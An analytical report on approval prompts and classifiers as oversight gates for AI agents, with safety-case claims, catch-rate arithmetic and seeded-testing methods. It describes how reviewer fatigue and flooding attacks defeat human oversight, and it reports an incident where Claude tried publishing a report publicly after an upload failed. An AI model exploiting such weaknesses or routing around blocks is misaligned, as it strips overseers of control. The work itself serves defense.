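| Condition for crediting an operator | Usual approval prompt |
|---|---|
| The signal stays until someone responds | Met, because the action waits |
| Enough time to respond | Mostly met, though the user may be in a hurry |
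| Independent of the fault | Partly met. A gate outside the model still works when the agent errs, but the prompt may repeat the agent's own description |
| Stands out from routine signals | Rarely met, because harmless and dangerous requests often look alike |
| Written procedure and training | Rarely met for ordinary users |
| Stated and verified workload | Rarely met |
| Regular testing of the response | Rarely met. Anthropic's planted commands were a single study of hired testers |

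A developer could fix most of the unmet conditions, but the comparison would still be flawed because an alarm signals the state of the plant, while a prompt is a request for consent to an action.

If a plant operator ignores an alarm, the accident continues, but if a user ignores an approval prompt, the agent's action is blocked. The prompt is safer in this respect, because even a user who has fallen asleep stops a dangerous command. But the difference also means that the operator's 0.1 describes another kind of failure. Operators fail mainly by not noticing the alarm, not understanding it or running out of time, whereas users fail by clicking "approve".

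The correct response to a given alarm is nearly always the same, so drilling operators until they respond automatically makes the plant safer. Automatic approval of an agent's prompts is dangerous because the correct response is usually yes but occasionally no. No fixed procedure works when the same command is fine in one folder and ruinous in another. An agent may also explain persuasively why its action is necessary, whereas an alarm comes with no argument for leaving the pressure high. And the user may want what the action would bring, such as the lounge pass, while no operator wants the tank to overflow.

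HSE's guidance on operator response excludes people whose own mistake would start the accident. Layers of protection analysis treats such a mistake as a cause of the accident, so the person who made it can't also count as a safeguard against it. Someone who approves a ruinous deletion seems to be in a similar position. The case for counting the user as a safeguard is stronger when the agent proposed the deletion because of its own error or an attacker's planted instructions, since the agent then started the trouble and the user was there to stop it. The case is much weaker when the user typed "clean up the old files" without remembering what was in them, because the same misunderstanding produces both the instruction and the approval.

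Plants usually handle their most dangerous commands with interlocks rather than by asking someone to confirm them. HSE describes interlocks as preventing control actions that might start a hazard, whether an operator or the control system attempts them. After Buncefield, the investigators recommended a "high integrity system" to prevent tanks from overflowing, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses*. The equivalent for an agent is a software rule that blocks deletion of the live database, whoever has approved it.

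## What the cases share, and a safety argument worked through

Developers can't write such a rule for every dangerous action, because the danger often depends on the circumstances. For the remaining actions, a safety argument has to rely on a classifier, a person or both. This table summarizes what the earlier cases show about relying on a person. For drug alerts, browser warnings and plant alarms, "refusing" means heeding the warning.

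| Case | Load per person | Share of requests dangerous or wrong | What the reviewer sees | Who bears the cost of refusing | Did anyone measure a catch rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital drug alerts | About one per 13 orders in Medina | About 1 in 11 called for action in one study | A warning about the doctor's own order | The doctor, who redoes the order, and sometimes the patient, who waits | Only indirectly, by judging overrides afterwards |
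| Browser malware warnings | Under three in five weeks | Nearly all | A warning before the page | The user, who loses the page | Yes: about 77% in Chrome, 93% in Firefox |
| Warnings about phone apps | Under five a day | 37% | The app's permissions | The participant, who still has to install three apps | Yes: 87%, falling to 55% or 76% in three weeks |
| Login approvals | Usually one per sign-in | Low, unless an intruder has the password | A request to sign in | Almost nobody | Roughly: about 99% refuse the first simple request |
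| AI ratings of mammograms | 50 scans | 24% | The scan and the AI's rating | Nobody, in an experiment | Yes: about 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
| Insurance denials | Up to 121,000 in two months | Unknown | Codes, without the patient's file | The insurer, which pays the claim | No |
| Claude Code prompts | Dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, according to Anthropic | Unknown in ordinary use | The command | The user, whose task stalls | Yes, with hired testers: 13.6% |
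| Simulated errands | 18 prompts, or 10 after a model's filter | 39%, or 70% after the filter | A plain description of the action | Nobody, in an experiment | Yes, for overreach: 60%, or 54% after the filter |
| Four approval screens | 12 requests | 50% | A short description, or up to a full account | Nobody, in an experiment | Yes: 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |
| Plant alarms | Target under 12 an hour, but 275 in 11 minutes at Milford Haven | Unknown | An alarm and the control screens | The company, which may lose production | Rarely: engineers usually assume 90% |

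### Which differences go with better refusal

People refused most reliably when they already knew the answer or had good reason to believe the warning. An account owner knows whether they are signing in, and the browsers' malware list was rarely wrong. People did worst when they had to work out the answer themselves, for example what a command would do, or what a scan showed when the AI suggested something else. This pattern fits most of the table, but the cases differ in so many ways that it is only an impression.

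People didn't reliably refuse well when the load was light, as in cases such as the mammogram readings and the phone warnings, or when a high share of the requests were bad, as with the filtered group in Yan's errands experiment.

Experiments that show different people the same requests on different screens are better evidence than comparisons between cases. In the four-screen study, people with more information refused more forbidden requests and understood them better. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports that people answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly with the short description and 82% with the most helpful screen. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning also raised refusals, but mostly through its layout, and it improved understanding only a little.

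The studies can't show how much the downside of refusing matters, because none of them gave similar reviewers the same requests while varying who bore that downside. In several of the experiments, refusing had no downside for anyone.

The best of the four screens can't be credited with the whole difference between the 75.8% caught by its reviewers and the 13.6% caught by Anthropic's testers. Reviewers using the plainest screen in the same study caught 45%, so about half of the gap was present without the better screen. The two studies also differed in their tasks, reviewers and share of dangerous requests.

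### The argument as claims and defeaters

Suppose a company wants an agent to maintain its files and customer database, and wants to argue that its controls make this safe enough. Its top claim should cover the reviewers and their workload as well as the software. For example, it could claim that for the next six months, with the current reviewers each handling no more than 60 requests a day, at most 3 dangerous actions will run per 10,000 actions on average.

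The supporting claims follow the chain of conditions that a gate has to meet, with one more about time.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every dangerous action reaches a control that could stop it | Code review, attempts to get around the gate, a comparison of the action log with the approval log | A standing permission lets the action run. The classifier marks it safe. The agent uses a tool that the gate doesn't cover |
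| 2. The prompt truthfully describes the action that will run | A display built from the software's own record, tests that change an action after approval | The answer attaches to another request. The agent's explanation hides the danger |
| 3. The reviewer notices what the request is about | Seeded test requests, review times | Reviewers answer faster than anyone could read |
| 4. The reviewer understands what the action would do | Seeded test requests, questions afterwards | The danger lies in a file or an earlier step that the prompt leaves out |
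| 5. The reviewer refuses | Seeded test requests | Reviewers recognize the tests. A deadline makes them approve real requests that they would refuse in a test |
| 6. The refusal holds | A log of what the agent did after each refusal | The agent reaches the same outcome another way |
| 7. Claims 1 to 6 stay true for six months | Repeated tests, a list of changes that require a new test | Habituation, new reviewers, a new model, more standing permissions |

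Standing permissions are a defeater that is easy to overlook, because users create them one at a time after the engineers have finished testing. AWS calls them persistent trust grants, and notes that people then exercise judgment when they create the grant instead of at each action. It recommends making each grant revocable and limiting it to a specific command or resource. A wildcard grant, which approves every future operation of one type, effectively removes human oversight of those operations. The evidence for claim 1 should therefore include a current list of standing permissions.

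Claim 2 can fail even when every prompt is accurate. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) examines harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and decides when to ask the user. If a harness tracks only one "current request", a person's answer can attach to a request they never saw. To prevent this, the harness can give each request its own identifier and reject any answer whose identifier is unknown or already used. It should also withdraw all open requests when the user stops the agent, so that a late "yes" has no effect. Because the model can describe a dangerous command in reassuring terms, the harness should show its own warning before the model's explanation.

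A seeded test request checks claims 3 to 5 together, since a reviewer who refuses it has usually noticed the problem, understood it and acted on it, so the operator doesn't have to estimate a separate rate for each step. When a reviewer approves a test request, the operator has to ask why, because the approval alone doesn't show which step failed.

The agent's behavior after a refusal also matters. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. Claude was working around a technical failure, but an agent could try to get around a person's refusal in the same way, and the reviewer's catch rate would not show it.

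Claim 7 has the least evidence. The longest experiment in the table to measure a catch rate lasted three weeks, and the rate fell in both groups. Claim 1 can also weaken as users add standing permissions, even if the software doesn't change. A company that tests its gate in January and cites the result in June assumes that nothing important has changed.

### Ten thousand actions, twenty of them dangerous

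Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The rates in this example come from studies with different people and different tasks, so they can be used to compare the arrangements but not to predict any company's results. The classifier catches 89% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's tester study, and flags 0.4% of harmless ones, as in sessions of Anthropic's employees. The person catches either 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers did, or 75.8%, as the reviewers did with the best of the four screens.

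When the classifier sends what it flags to a person, a dangerous action stops only if both catch it. If the person catches a share *c* of the dangerous requests they see, then

dangerous actions that run = 20 × (1 − 0.89 × *c*)

| Arrangement | Requests the person sees | Share of those that are dangerous | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides on everything and catches 13.6% | 10,000 | 0.2% | 17.3 |
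| The classifier blocks what it flags | 0 | – | 2.2 |
| The classifier refers what it flags to a person who catches 13.6% | 58 | 31% | 17.6 |
| The classifier refers what it flags to a person who catches 75.8% | 58 | 31% | 6.5 |

If a person catches 13.6% of the dangerous actions they review, referring only the requests that the classifier flags is slightly worse than asking them about everything, because nobody sees the 2.2 dangerous actions that the classifier misses. The person would have to catch 15.3% of the dangerous actions referred to them to stop as many as they would by reviewing everything.

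That may well happen, because referral changes what the person sees. The classifier refers about 18 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, which raises the base rate of dangerous actions from 0.2% to 31%. The person also reads 58 requests instead of 10,000. At 33 seconds each, the median time with the best of the four screens, that takes about half an hour instead of 92 hours.

Still, a person reviewing flagged actions cannot stop more dangerous actions than a classifier that blocks outright, since the person can only release what the classifier has flagged. Referral helps by letting the person release harmless actions that would otherwise be blocked. Reviewers with the best screen approved 86% of harmless requests, so they would release about 34 of the 40 harmless actions along with 4.3 dangerous ones, or about eight harmless actions for each dangerous one. This may be a good trade if a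 mistake means restoring a file from a backup, but a terrible one if it means sending customer records to a stranger.

A company can block some kinds of action outright and refer the rest for approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve "hard denies", such as sending code or secrets outside. Users who want to take one of these actions have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

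Setting the classifier to flag more actions would send more of the dangerous ones to the person, but also many more harmless ones. With the error rates of the fast stage of Anthropic's classifier (6.6% of overreaching actions missed, 8.5% of harmless ones flagged), the person would see 867 requests, about 2% of them dangerous. If the person still caught 75.8% of the dangerous ones, 5.8 dangerous actions would run instead of 6.5. The review would take eight hours, and a person reading 15 times as many requests probably wouldn't maintain that catch rate.

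Only outright blocking meets the company's target of 3, and it does so only on average. If the classifier's misses are independent, more than three dangerous actions would still run in about one in six batches of 10,000, and only one batch in ten would have none. By the standard plant engineers use for an operator's response, the classifier falls just short of a tenfold risk reduction, and a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions reduces the risk by a factor of less than 1.2.

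The last arrangement also depends on claim 7. If the person's catch rate fell from 75.8% in the same proportion as refusals fell among the phone users whose warnings never changed, it would drop to about 48%. Then 11.5 dangerous actions would run instead of 6.5, with the software working exactly as before.

### Rare targets

Research on visual search suggests that the increase in base rate from 0.2% to 31% could improve the person's catch rate. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people searching images became "disturbingly inaccurate" when their target rarely appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images and 30% of targets that appeared in 1%.

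People can miss very rare targets even more often. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the example of 10,000 actions, the 20 dangerous ones would probably be of several kinds, each making up less than 0.2% of the total.

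Expertise doesn't protect people from this effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months, which raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Later, six of them read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in their normal work.

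The hospital and the laboratory differed in more than the share of scans that showed cancer. For example, the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because people should be more motivated when they think a real patient is involved. They couldn't keep everything else equal, because hospital staff would notice if half of all routine scans showed cancer, and a laboratory test with cancer in 1% of scans would require thousands of normal scans.

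Reading a permission prompt differs from searching an image, so these figures may not carry over to agents. In the mammogram study, misses were 2.5 times as common at the low rate. If the 24% miss rate with the best of the four screens rose by the same factor, reviewers would miss about 60% of forbidden requests. The study that tested those screens warns that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, and it recommends that future studies vary how common violations are. Nobody seems to have done this yet for permission prompts.

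The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only remedy that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people after each image whether they had been right, but it also raised false alarms.

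Some of these misses may be slips in pressing the key rather than failures to see the target. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people who nearly always answer "absent" can develop a habit of pressing that key before they have looked properly. To allow for this, an approval gate could wait a few seconds before running each approved action, so that the reviewer can take the approval back.

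### A simulation in which asking more often makes things worse

In the example of 10,000 actions, the person's catch rate stays the same however many requests they see. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. It uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of which Turan judged should be blocked or need a person's approval. Software gives each action a risk score and sends those that score above a threshold to the reviewer. The rest run automatically.

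The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous request depends on *ℓ*, the number of requests they have reviewed, and on *C*, their capacity:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

The reviewer catches everything up to request *C*. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%, where it stays. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onward.

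Turan varied the threshold to find what share of actions the software should send to the reviewer. Dangerous actions run automatically if it sends too few, and the reviewer becomes exhausted if it sends too many.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that run at the best share | Dangerous actions that run if the software sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
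| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three simulated reviewers, sending every action for approval is worse than sending a well-chosen subset. Turan says this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about real people. The simulated reviewers never recover with rest, and they start out perfect, although real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Two-thirds of the actions in the simulation are dangerous, so its percentages don't apply to an agent that rarely does anything dangerous.

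The labels are Turan's own judgments. Three versions of a language model, told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, agreed only moderately on the same actions (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. A company that wants to measure its reviewers' catch rate faces the same problem, because it first has to decide which requests they should have refused.

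Whatever the exact curve, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops is the share sent to them multiplied by their catch rate at that workload. Sending more requests helps only if the share sent rises by a larger factor than the catch rate falls. Suppose reviewers behave like Anthropic's testers, who caught about 17% early on and 5% after 50 prompts, and that the workload caused the decline. Sending everything would then stop about 5% of dangerous actions late in a long session. A classifier that forwarded 89% of the dangerous actions and few others could keep reviewers at 17% and stop about 15%, which is better but still poor.

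Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear out a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews. Under a cautious policy that sends 88% of routine actions for approval, 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews, and the attack succeeds about 40% of the time. Under a policy that sends 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions to have any chance. By about 250, the attack succeeds 80% of the time under either policy. Asking for approval less often therefore only increases the number of harmless actions the attacker needs. A limit on how many requests an agent can make in one session would help under either policy.

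### Measuring the catch rate in service

Airports already use seeded tests on the people who inspect bags. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, bombs and knives onto images of real luggage, a technique called threat image projection. This gives screeners practice and feedback they would otherwise lack, because real threats are rare. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many airports, following an EU regulation, retrain screeners who find too few of the projected threats and require them to pass a test before they return to work.

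At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the projected threats. This may overstate how well they would find real ones, because screeners could learn to look for clumsy projections instead of weapons. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they considered about 34% flawed or unrealistic, after a correction for how the images were chosen. Some showed an object passing through the heel of a shoe, and others put a gun where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% for images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those with the threat in a bag.

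*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report that baggage screeners missed as many as 95% of threats. That figure comes from a different source and can't be compared directly with the 88%, but it is a reason to distrust a catch rate based on a single kind of test.

An approval gate's test requests can be unrealistic in the same way. A reviewer who rejects a command to erase the whole disk during a session about fonts may still approve a plausible command that deletes the wrong folder. Operators could build better tests from past incidents and near misses, with real file names and the agent's usual style of explanation. The software must also keep a harmful test command from running if the reviewer approves it, as it did in Anthropic's study. The mammogram researchers gave the added scans fictitious names and kept them out of the official records,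 and no radiologist reported recognizing one as a test.

Test requests can also make a reviewer better at spotting dangers, but probably only dangers like those in the tests. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, where one image in ten contained a T. Adding 50 images with known targets and feedback helped the students find more of the targets in the other images. The gain came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone. When the researchers used two different targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the added images. A reviewer who regularly sees test deletions may therefore get better at spotting deletions but not leaks.

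*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not make breast screening more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

The number of test requests an operator needs depends on the miss rate it wants to claim. If a reviewer approves a share *p* of dangerous requests, the chance that they refuse all of *n* independent test requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the reviewer's miss rate is below *p*, the operator needs enough tests to make that chance 5% or less. With *p* at 10%, 0.9²⁸ is 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%, so the operator needs 29 tests with no approvals. If the operator allows one approval, it needs more tests.

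| Claim at 95% confidence | Tests needed if the reviewer refuses all | Tests needed if the reviewer approves one |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Misses fewer than 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Misses fewer than 1% | 299 | 473 |

Good reviewers often fail these tests. Someone who misses 5% of dangerous requests has only a 23% chance of refusing 29 in a row, so an operator who wants to claim a miss rate below 10% needs either a much better reviewer or a larger sample with a few approvals allowed. The test requests also have to differ from one another, because 29 copies of one command only measure how well the reviewer recognizes that command.

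Adding 299 test requests to the 10,000 actions would raise the base rate from 0.2% to 3.1%. Rare-target research suggests that reviewers might then miss fewer dangerous requests than they normally would, so the test could understate their usual miss rate. Adding only 20 tests per 10,000 actions would still double the base rate, and collecting 299 would take about 150,000 actions. Several reviewers can share the tests, as the 14 radiologists did, but the result is then an average for the group. If nine reviewers refuse everything dangerous and a tenth approves everything, the group misses about 10% of dangerous requests, but every one that goes to the tenth reviewer runs.

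When a classifier decides which requests a person sees, the tests should resemble the requests it refers. Because the person sees fewer requests, each test also changes the mix more. Adding 29 tests to the 58 referred requests would raise the dangerous share from 31% to 54%.

Claim 7 requires repeating the tests. Five tests a month would take little effort but would be weak evidence, because a reviewer who misses 20% of dangerous requests would pass all five about a third of the time. Several months of combined results would reveal such a reviewer, who could approve dangerous actions in the meantime. The operator should also test again after a change of model, reviewers or screen. As with airport screeners, the safety case should specify what happens when a reviewer falls below the minimum. For example, the agent could lose permission to delete or send anything until its reviewers pass again.
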